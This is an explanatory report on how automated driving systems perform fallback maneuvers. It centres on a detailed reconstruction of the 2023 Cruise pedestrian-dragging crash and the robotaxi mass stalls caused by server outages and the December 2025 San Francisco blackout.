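# When a driverless car's scripted fallback maneuver makes things worse

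## How driverless cars fall back when they cannot carry on

Driverless cars travel with nobody at the wheel. Companies such as Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China run fleets of them as robotaxis in city traffic. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving, replaces the driver. Sometimes an ADS cannot carry on, for example when a sensor breaks, water covers the road, or another vehicle hits the car. Engineers therefore build in a fallback maneuver, a preset response that usually stops the car.

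Stopping is usually sensible, but sometimes the prepared response makes matters worse. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, halted, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On other occasions, many cars from one fleet have stopped in traffic at about the same time. The fault may have been in software that had learned from data, in rules that engineers wrote by hand, or in how the two fitted together, and telling which requires some knowledge of how the parts work.

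### From sensors to steering

Most driverless cars work in stages, each passing its results to the next. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings many times a second. Perception software uses these measurements to list nearby objects and label each one as a car, a pedestrian or something else. It also keeps an object track for each, which is a running estimate of its position and motion. Prediction software estimates where the objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and control software turns these into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. An error in an early stage affects the later ones. If perception loses track of a pedestrian, the planning software cannot take that person into account, however good its rules are.

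Engineers build some of these stages by machine learning and others by hand. A learned component is software whose behavior engineers fit to data, typically a neural network trained on many recorded examples. Perception usually relies on such networks because nobody can write a rule that picks out a person in every coat and posture. Prediction often relies on them too. In Cruise's cars, a deep-learning model predicted each tracked object's likely path from the object's motion and the surrounding scene, according to the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent's technical analysis of the 2023 crash is an appendix to the report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise.

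The share of hand-written rules, instructions of the form "if this condition, do that", tends to grow further along the chain. Planning software commonly mixes such rules with learned parts, while control software relies largely on the known physics of the vehicle. How Cruise divided its software between rules and learned parts is only partly public, because most of the detail on perception and planning is blacked out in the released version of Exponent's analysis. Some developers have moved toward a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a network must still contain the same abilities implicitly.

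Engineers mostly write fallback maneuvers by hand rather than training a model to produce them. The events that require these maneuvers are rare, so there is little data to learn from, and engineers want an emergency response they can read and test line by line. But a hand-written fallback still relies on the car's perception system for information about the street, and that system is largely learned.

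### What a fallback is for

In an ordinary car the driver is the fallback, and takes over if cruise control cuts out. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels by how it divides the work between driver and system. At Levels 1 and 2 a driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must also handle the fallback itself. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, so their passengers have no part in the driving. They drive themselves only within an operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather and road conditions their makers designed them for.

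For a driverless car, SAE International defines fallback as the response by which the automated driving system achieves a "minimal risk condition" after a failure leaves it unable to drive reliably or the car leaves its operational design domain. SAE treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can perform one may be unable to perform the other. For example, a car whose main power supply has failed needs a second source to reach the roadside.

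The two events cover many situations. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for a fallback. Some are faults or other problems within the design domain, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link, flash ice, or an accident involving the car itself. Others arise at the domain's edge. They added a third group for whatever the designers had not considered, including combinations of events "beyond imagination" and passengers who misbehave. SAE's definition does not list a crash as a reason for fallback, but companies prepare responses to crashes too, and in this report "fallback maneuver" includes those responses.

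The minimal risk condition (MRC) is the state in which the maneuver should end. SAE International defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that the ADS, or a person using the car, can bring about "to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024) observes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. Kröger and Brettin take the term to mean the state with the least risk in the current situation, though they too warn that this state is not necessarily safe. The standard's wording favors Koopman's reading, since it mentions only reducing the risk.

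SAE also did not set a limit on the remaining risk. J3016 is a vocabulary and states that it imposes no requirements. A stopped car can therefore still pose more risk than people are prepared to accept, which is why Brettin and colleagues distinguish a "minimal risk condition" from a "safe state". The definition of a minimal risk condition mentions only the risk of a crash. It leaves out the harm a stationary car may do by blocking an ambulance behind it, and the harm further movement may do to somebody the car has already hit.

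Where and how the car stops can also vary. SAE allows for a halt in the car's current path, a maneuver out of the active lane, or even a drive back to the depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and slow gently, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might have to stop immediately.

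An ADS can carry out the fallback maneuver only if it still works well enough to do so. If a catastrophic failure disables it entirely, a separate function of the vehicle may bring the car to a controlled stop wherever it is. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback, although the two can look identical to a bystander.

### Where the car stops

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has begun to classify these maneuvers. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1) divides them by whether the car stops in a traffic lane or on the road shoulder. There are two types of lane stop. In a straight stop, the simplest maneuver, the car brakes along its present line. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane around a bend. The first edition, published in July 2024, is still current and sets detailed requirements and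 tests only for the two lane stops. A second part, still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote in 2026, covers the shoulder stop, which is much harder for the car's perception system because the car must cross or leave a lane and find room.

This scheme has no separate type for leaving the road altogether, though SAE mentions a return to the depot, and engineers use the term "limping home", which means driving on slowly, with reduced abilities, to an exit or a parking area.

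The maneuver that ISO describes is gentler than hard emergency braking. It aims to stop the car in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. The car may break a traffic rule, for instance by stopping in a lane. Collision avoidance stays active during the maneuver, so a car heading for the shoulder should still brake for a cyclist if its software has detected one. Once the maneuver has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself.

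### Cruise's ladder

Cruise's scheme for malfunctions shows how a company turns such categories into instructions. Its software continuously monitored the car's critical hardware and software. When it detected a lasting fault, it placed the car in one of five degraded states, DS1 to DS5, with a higher number meaning that less driving ability remained. Exponent reproduced the scheme from Cruise's safety report of November 2022, and the table summarizes it.

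| State | Condition of the car | Prescribed response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless fault; full ability to drive and to fall back | Work on to the end of the shift, then go in for service |
| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system; can still drive and fall back | Finish the current trip, under stricter driving limits if needed, and return to the depot; take no new trips |
| DS3 | Fault that puts driving or fallback at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside, park, switch on the hazard lights |
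| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions; backup functions carry out the fallback | Slow gradually to a stop while steering clear of high-risk areas such as intersections; park, hazard lights |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Brake quickly to a stop in the lane; park, hazard lights |

From DS3 upward, field staff had to come and collect the car. The scripted maneuvers get simpler as the car becomes less capable, until at the last level it only has to brake. A car that has lost its main driving functions should not change lanes, so a more severely impaired car stops in a worse position.

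However, the scheme ranks the car's condition and takes little account of the street. Two cars with the same DS3 fault receive the same instruction, even if one is on an empty avenue and the other has a fallen cyclist beside its wheels. The software that judges whether a roadside spot is "safe" has to tell these cases apart, and it depends on the map and on perception. Cruise had a separate protocol for crashes, which estimated how severe a collision was and prescribed a stopping maneuver to match. That protocol also needed a correct account of the scene to choose the right maneuver.

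### Trigger, diagnosis, action

Every fallback has three steps. A trigger starts it, a diagnosis establishes the car's situation, and a prescribed action follows. Any one step can go wrong while the others work.

Suppose a delivery van has only one fallback, which is to find a clear stretch of curb and park if the forward camera gives no usable picture for a full second. As the van leaves an underpass, low sun whites out the picture for slightly more than a second, and the van pulls over in rush hour even though nothing has broken. The trigger is too sensitive in this case, but it could also miss a real problem. Mud might blur the lens without blanking it, so that the picture still counts as usable and the van keeps driving when it can't see well.

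In another case, the camera really does fail. The side sensors show a clear curb, but a cyclist is riding close to the van's side, and the perception software has just stopped tracking her. The van steers into her. The trigger and the rule both worked as the engineers intended, but the diagnosis that the curb was clear was false.

Now suppose that the camera has failed and the curb really is clear, but only because it is in front of a fire station. The van measures everything correctly and parks across the station's exit. The prescribed action causes the harm, because the engineers wrote "a clear stretch of curb" without considering why a curb on a busy street might be empty. One could also call this a failed diagnosis, if one thinks the software should have recognized the fire station. Which description fits depends on how much of the situation one expects the car to take in, and much of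 the argument over misfiring fallbacks is about that expectation.

Existing standards and research cover some steps better than others. ISO left out of its standard how a car detects failures and decides to start a maneuver, because the possible cases are numerous and the industry has no agreed way to classify them. Kröger and Brettin came across this problem when they worked through five kinds of failure with a small group of experts. In most of their scenarios the car could start and complete its maneuver, but in some it would have kept driving in conditions it was not designed for.

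Brettin and colleagues state that a car that stops without analyzing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk maneuver, even if it happens to stop in an acceptable spot. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated the simplest fallback, braking in a straight line, for a car that loses its connection on an urban road with another vehicle following. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the driver behind reacted, and concluded that on their assumptions this fallback can count as unsafe. The simulation covered only one situation, but it is enough to show that simply stopping has its own risks.

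### What people at a distance can do

The ADS cannot resume by itself after a fallback, so a person has to be involved. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance staff, who see the car's data over a network and confirm or suggest what it should do. SAE International defines remote assistance as "information or advice" that a human elsewhere gives when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still does the driving, whereas in remote driving the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

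SAE's examples show where remote assistance helps most. In one, a car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In another, a car cannot get past unexpected roadworks, and the assistant draws it a new path. In both cases the assistant understands something the car could not, the car is standing still, and a delay of half a minute does little harm.

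Remote staff cannot safeguard the first seconds after an impact unless the car is programmed to wait for their reply before it moves, because they need time to receive a picture, understand it and respond. In the Cruise crash, according to Koopman's reconstruction, remote staff connected when the car was already partway through its pullover.

When a driverless car stops and waits for help, a remote operator must work out what is happening inside and around it, whether the cause of the stop has gone, and whether to send the car back into traffic, leave it where it is, or move it to a better place, according to Kröger and Brettin. A stop on the shoulder may become dangerous as traffic changes, and if the car is standing in a highway lane, the operator must respond almost at once. The operator relies mainly on the car's own sensors and may not see what they miss, but can sometimes recognize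 something in a camera image that the software did not. One operator may oversee several vehicles, and the work can change suddenly from monotony to overload. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, at least until operators gain experience. They base this on an analysis of the task for privately owned cars, not on measurements of operators at work, and they expect fleets to raise further problems.

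A fallback that relies on a remote operator can also fail when the network does. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches a construction site outside its design domain and requests help. A remote operator guides it in, but the connection fails halfway through. The operator can no longer control the car, and nobody designed the ADS to drive or fall back there. The car's behavior is then undefined, and it might hit a worker or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Engineers have mostly tried to avoid this by sending remotely operated cars only where reception is good, but almost no network is reliable enough to support a safety argument. Brettin and colleagues propose instead that remote staff take a car only where it could still reach an adequate stop without them, using a system built solely for that purpose.

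## The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then began a fallback maneuver with her still underneath. The main evidence is Quinn Emanuel's report on how the company behaved afterwards and Exponent's analysis of what the car did. Cruise (2024) filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides in the state. The software engineer Dan Luu remarks in his notes on the filing that failures at technology companies rarely lead to a public investigation this detailed.

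Exponent worked from logs, video and documents that Cruise supplied. Its engineers also inspected the car, replayed the recorded data frame by frame and interviewed Cruise staff, but they did not vouch that the material they received was complete. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) describes Exponent as a firm "known for working with defendants" and complains that Cruise blacked out even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman, who merged the timelines in the two reports, recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favorably as possible. Findings that count against the company are therefore more trustworthy than findings that excuse it.

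Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Technicians had dealt with a calibration request for one camera that morning and confirmed the fix, and the car was not in any of Cruise's degraded states when it reached the intersection. Koopman calls the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning that a system works as designed but its design cannot handle the situation.

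### Eight seconds on 5th Street

The car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, which becomes 5th Street after Market Street. It was in the right of two lanes, with a Nissan Sentra to its left. After the light turned green and both cars pulled away, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

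The table lists events by seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car's front bumper touched the pedestrian. The times come from Exponent, and Koopman read the first two speeds from Exponent's graphs.

| Time (s) | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
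| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Cruise car sends brake and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Front bumper touches her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | Cruise car stops for the first time | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and drags her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph |
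| 5.8 | Wheel-speed check puts the car in a degraded state | slowing begins |
| 8.8 | Cruise car comes to rest | 0 |

One of the Cruise car's lidars detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before contact, while she was still on the sidewalk, and the software classified her correctly and tracked her until the Nissan hit her. As she crossed in front of the car, its learned prediction model calculated that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The car kept accelerating and more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane. She cleared the lane in time, but Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would also have had more time to respond to what happened next.

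By 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked whether either path conflicted with the car's own route. According to Exponent, it did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. The car moved slightly to the right within its lane, reduced that shift a moment later, and drove on.

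The Nissan's driver hit the pedestrian without braking. She stayed on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds while it swerved left over the centerline and then back toward the Cruise car's lane. During that time, the Cruise software began to track her only intermittently. She landed face down in the left part of the Cruise car's lane, and the software last recognized her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car hit her.

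The software then commanded the car to brake in response to "occupied space" ahead, an obstacle it had detected but not accurately tracked. Braking slowed the car by only half a mile per hour before it hit her. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact", but Exponent's data show that almost all of the slowing came after contact.

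### How the collision protocol chose a pullover

Cruise's crash protocol detects the contact, sorts the object into one of two classes, estimates which side of the car was involved, assigns a severity, and then picks a maneuver. Cruise blacked out the tables that link these steps, but enough of Exponent's text is legible to locate the mistake.

The system detects a collision by combining several streams of data and comparing them with a threshold that varies with the circumstances. In this crash, it registered the impact.

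The system then sorts the object into "motor vehicle/large object" or "vulnerable road user/small object". Anything it cannot identify as a motor vehicle or another large object goes into the second class, so an unclassified shape is treated the same as a recognized pedestrian. This step also worked because of that cautious default, so Exponent ruled out the patchy recognition of the pedestrian as a cause of what the car did after the impact.

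The system misidentified which side of the car had hit the pedestrian. To choose between front, rear, left and right, it used the object tracks from just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was lying so low and so close to the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent up and out toward the neighboring lane. With so few consistent detections, her object track was out of date and placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The system therefore recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her.

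Cruise ranks collisions by how likely they are to injure someone, with lower numbers for greater risk. The ranking depends on both the object hit and the side of the car involved. A frontal collision with a vulnerable road user would have led to an emergency stop, in which the car brakes and stays where it is. Because the system had recorded a side collision, it selected a less severe response, the "outermost lane stop", which is a pullover meant to take the car out of active traffic if possible.

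Cruise has not published its reasons for treating the two cases differently, but the distinction makes some sense. If a cyclist clips the side of a passing car and falls clear, the car can probably pull over without hurting anyone further, and doing so frees the lane. But moving is safe only if the person is clear of the car, and on October 2 the evidence for that was one unreliable object track. Koopman argues that the software should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, before the car moves.

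The car's first stop lasted 0.05 seconds, which was too short for anyone to correct the diagnosis. The software did not correct it either.

### The mislabeled lane edge

The car selected the wrong maneuver, an outermost lane stop, but even that did not require it to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. The only lane to its right was a bike lane, separated from traffic by flexible posts.

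The car relied on a semantic map, a stored map with labels for features such as lanes and their edges. The label for the edge of the outermost lane was wrong, so the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place, and the car started moving to reach one.

Exponent called the car's misidentification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would presumably have met the location requirement where it stood and stayed there, despite having misjudged the collision. Koopman gives the map less weight, because mapping errors are inevitable and a car that moves after a crash has to tolerate them. His criticism of the design is compatible with Exponent's explanation of why the car moved that night. Cruise's recall report attributed the movement to the misjudged collision and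 did not mention the map.

### How the dragging ended

The wide-angle camera on the car's left side captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so it had no tracked object to brake for.

About two seconds after the car moved off, its traction control, which limits wheelspin, recorded an event. Exponent attributes this to the pedestrian's body "physically resisting the motion of the vehicle". The wheels were turning by different amounts, and the difference accumulated until monitoring software put the car in a degraded state and ended the pullover, 5.8 seconds after contact.

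Cruise's engineers had designed this monitoring to detect malfunctions. In Luu's summary of Quinn Emanuel's timeline, the car reported a failed wheel-speed sensor, but a wheel was actually spinning on the pedestrian's leg. This was the software's second wrong diagnosis, and it happened to cut the maneuver short. Otherwise the car could have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or one full block. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet.

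Koopman and Exponent name different wheels, probably because they are describing two separate events. Koopman describes the left front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph at 3.8 seconds. Exponent traces the degraded state at 5.8 seconds to the left rear wheel, which had turned by a different amount from the other three. The Bolt's motor drives its front wheels, so a front wheel can spin under power while a rear wheel, with a leg caught against it, turns differently from the rest.

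Exponent calls the final stop "immediate", but Koopman points out that the car took three more seconds to halt, which fits the gradual slowing that Cruise prescribed for its fourth degraded state. The figures support Koopman because the car never exceeded 7.7 mph during the pullover, so its average deceleration over those three seconds was at most about 0.12 g. In the first stop, after it hit her, the average was 0.44 g.

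Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected too late to prevent the movement. The car sent them a short video within seconds of the impact and requested guidance, but Koopman (2024) notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that it did not wait for an answer. In his longer analysis, he says the staff connected within five seconds of contact. One remote operator later recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side", and another remembered seeing and hearing the bumps.

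Exactly when remote assistance (RA) connected is less certain than Koopman's timeline suggests. In a message that Luu reproduces, Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, told colleagues that the car had moved one or two lengths "before RA connection". Quinn Emanuel could not settle the question by interviewing the two operators, because one declined and the other did not reply.

The car's software judged the severity of the crash by itself. Cruise staff initially explained the pullover differently. Quinn Emanuel quotes notes from their preparation to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which link the pullover to remote staff having called the crash a "minor collision". Exponent's timeline makes this implausible, since the car moved off less than two seconds after the impact.

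### What a quicker or more cautious driver could have done

Whether a better driver could have prevented the impact is a separate question from whether one could have prevented the dragging. Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brake system, the Cruise car's last chance to avoid hitting the pedestrian by braking came 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. The car was then 21.5 feet from the point where it hit her. It didn't send a brake command until 0.53 seconds later, when it had traveled roughly 15 of those feet.

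Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left just over two seconds in which a brake command would have been early enough, and that is ample time for a computer to issue one.

Koopman argues that the car could physically have stopped in time. In his shorter article, he grants that some delay may be unavoidable, so a car that began to react only when the pedestrian landed would probably still have hit her, though at a lower speed. He adds that reacting faster may make a car brake hard for obstacles that are not there. His stronger argument is that the car had earlier reasons to slow down, since it had tracked her while she was stranded in traffic and then recorded a collision a few feet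 away.

Cruise employees called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a collision can quite foreseeably throw a pedestrian into another lane. Exponent made the more limited finding that the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might re-enter its lane was a contributing factor.

Exponent also asked whether a human driver could have avoided hitting her. It used published research on perception-response time, the time a driver takes to detect and identify a hazard, decide what to do and begin to act. At night, drivers take about 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard, and attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds when they expect one. Braking to a halt from the Cruise car's speed would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds.

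Exponent considered three moments when the driver might start to react: when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, when she separated from the Nissan, and when she landed in the lane. In each case it concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided her. Surprise, glare or the pillar beside the windshield might have kept some drivers from noticing the first impact.

That conclusion is sound for the two later starting points but weaker for the first. A driver who responded to the Nissan's impact in 2.0 seconds would have started braking about 0.9 seconds before contact, slightly ahead of Exponent's deadline of 0.78 seconds. A driver who needed 3.0 seconds would have hit the pedestrian before braking. Most drivers in the range would have been too late, but the quickest might have stopped in time.

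Koopman also criticizes the comparison because Exponent keeps changing the standard. Exponent treats the car as a highly capable machine whose confident predictions justify accelerating toward a pedestrian, but measures it against an ordinary human when it brakes late. If companies promote driverless cars for their constant attention and fast reactions, matching a surprised human at night is a low standard.

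The two do not disagree about the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have known that "an impact of some sort had occurred" and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver would not have needed to see the pedestrian or know which side of the car had hit her. This finding carries particular weight because Cruise hired the firm. It describes how an attentive driver should behave, and real drivers do not always meet that standard, as when the Nissan's driver fled the scene.

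### The recall and what became of Cruise

On October 3, the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix for detecting pedestrians near or under a car. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt and West decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall driving record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an engineering term for a rare situation at the limits of a design. Cruise's driverless cars stayed in service for about three more weeks.

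During that time, Cruise searched its driving records and ran simulations to find out how often something similar could happen. By October 26 it had estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. It paused all driverless operations that day, citing the estimate, California's decision against it two days earlier and a wish to improve public trust.

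The range is wide, and Cruise's own record fits the higher rate better. Cruise had driven more than five million miles up to the crash, according to Quinn Emanuel. If such collisions happened once in 100 million miles, the chance of at least one in five million miles would be about 5 percent. If they happened once in 10 million miles, it would be about 39 percent. One crash cannot establish the true rate, but it gives little support to the lower one.

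Cruise dated its recall report November 2, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that closed its investigation, gives the filing date as November 7. Recall 23E-086 covered all 950 driverless systems running the affected collision software. Cruise wrote in the report that, after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path, the defect could make the car try to pull over when it should stay still.

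Cruise's remedy was an update to the collision detection software, which it installed on its supervised test cars and promised to install on the driverless fleet before returning it to service. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2. The company did not explain in the recall report what it had changed, so outsiders could not tell whether the new software was better at locating a person near the car or just less likely to move the car after a collision.

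NHTSA's investigation was broader than the recall because it also examined whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The agency analyzed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those were collisions, and three caused injuries. In all five, the car had taken action to avoid the collision.

Koopman argues that the way Cruise disclosed the crash did more to end its operations than the crash itself. On October 3 its staff tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. They also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after senior colleagues knew it had not. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and did not find that staff had set out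 to mislead regulators. Smith, however, considers it clear that Cruise eventually misled the public intentionally. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors announced in December that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, none of Cruise's automated driving systems was operating on public roads.

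## Mass stalls when networks or remote staff fail

The Cruise car on 5th Street should have stayed where it first stopped and waited for a person. Robotaxi companies also have their cars stop and wait for much milder trouble, such as a lost connection or a traffic signal the software cannot read confidently. One car waiting in its lane for a minute does little harm, because other drivers go around it. If the same trouble affects a whole fleet, dozens or hundreds of cars wait at about the same time and block the streets. Such a mass stall can happen without a crash or a fault in any car.

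### How one rule stops many cars

A common-cause failure occurs when a single event disables several things that normally fail separately. A robotaxi fleet is prone to such failures because its cars run the same software and rely on the same phone networks, servers and staff. A blackout also affects many human drivers at once, but each driver decides independently how to respond.

The danger is easy to miss in figures for single cars. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each spends 1 percent of its time stopped in traffic, waiting for help. If the stops are unrelated, about eight cars are waiting at any moment, and the number almost never exceeds 20. If a shared cause stops every car at once, all 800 are waiting 1 percent of the time and driving normally otherwise. Each car's record and the average number waiting are the same in both cases.

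People often blame "the network" for a mass stall, but three different things can go wrong:

- The cellular link fails. Cars in the affected area lose contact and cars elsewhere carry on. The company's servers and staff are working but cannot reach the stranded cars.
- The company's servers fail. Cars lose contact even where the phone signal is perfect, because the computers that relay their data and the staff's replies are down.
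- Remote staff receive more requests than they can answer. Every message gets through, but the replies come late, and the cars leave one by one as staff work through the backlog.

More staff would help only with the overload, a backup phone network only with the lost link, and a backup server only with the server failure. One event can also cause several of these problems at once. For example, a large power cut may knock out both traffic signals and phone masts.

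### Cruise's lost connections

Wired's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) opens with the account of Calvin Hu, who pulled up at an intersection near Golden Gate Park around midnight on June 28, 2022. Two driverless Cruise cars were in front of him and a third was in the next lane. When the light turned green, none of them moved. Stationary Cruise cars also blocked a paratransit bus, which carries disabled passengers, from the front and back.

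Nearly 60 Cruise cars across the city lost touch with a company server and became disabled over 90 minutes that night, according to internal messages seen by Wired and quoted in SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Blocked SF Streets More Frequently Than We Knew* (2022). The 90 minutes cover the period in which cars dropped out, so any one car may have been stopped for more or less time. An eyewitness counted as many as 20 cars stopped for about two hours at Gough and Fulton streets, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI.

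Accounts of the recovery differ. Data Center Dynamics' *Server outage causes Cruise self-driving cars to block traffic* reports that staff collected every car by hand. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* reports that staff recovered some cars with remote assistance and collected others by hand. If the second account is right, Cruise regained contact with some of the cars while they were still in the street.

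In an earlier failure, on the evening of May 18, 2022, Cruise lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while its cars stood in the street, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets*, which draws on Wired's reporting. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of that reporting, lists at least four losses of contact between May and early July. A Cruise employee also wrote anonymously to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity", according to Data Center Dynamics. The server explanation comes from messages between Cruise employees, which makes it more credible than a statement prepared for the press.

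A Level 4 car can steer and brake without a remote server. A company may still want its cars to stop when they lose contact, because nobody can then see what the cars are doing, speak to the passengers or order the cars off the road. That precaution is defensible for one car, but the whole fleet shares a server, so under the same rule a server failure would stop every car.

The stall in San Francisco's North Beach district on August 11, 2023 had a different stated cause. According to press accounts at the time, up to ten Cruise cars stopped for about 15 minutes and then drove on. Cruise said that a large music festival, Outside Lands, had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars. If so, the cellular link failed while Cruise's own servers kept working. This explanation comes from Cruise itself, and it leaves unclear why a festival in Golden Gate Park would have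 affected cars on the other side of the city.

### The blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic signals went dark across a large part of the city, where hundreds of Waymo robotaxis were operating.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from remote assistance, and the car waits at the intersection until the answer arrives. At a January 9 hearing, Waymo lawyer Jack Stoddard said the company had introduced this check early in its deployment, with a deliberate bias toward requesting confirmation, and that it had worked well in smaller outages (California Public Utilities Commission, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026).

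A car waiting this way has not malfunctioned or ended its trip, so one can dispute whether it has reached a minimal risk condition. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the answer affects how to classify the whole system. If the ADS keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it awaits help, it belongs at Level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

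Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC a timeline in a January 30 filing. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for about five hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning cars to its depots, but only because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

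Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account of the afternoon. She told the city's supervisors at a hearing on March 2, 2026 that problems with driverless cars had begun "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her account and Waymo's may both be accurate if a few early stalls caused trouble on the street but did not stand out in Waymo's fleet-wide figures.

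Waymo has attributed the spike to the scale and length of the outage and to its software's cautious behavior at fully dark signals. Nightfall may also have contributed, since the sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 p.m. in late December and unlit signals are harder to see at night. However, Waymo did not cite this as a cause, and traffic was also getting worse by then.

The cars handled most crossings correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, reports that the company's fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But Fortune described some cars waiting before the intersection with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of it, so that drivers had to swerve around them.

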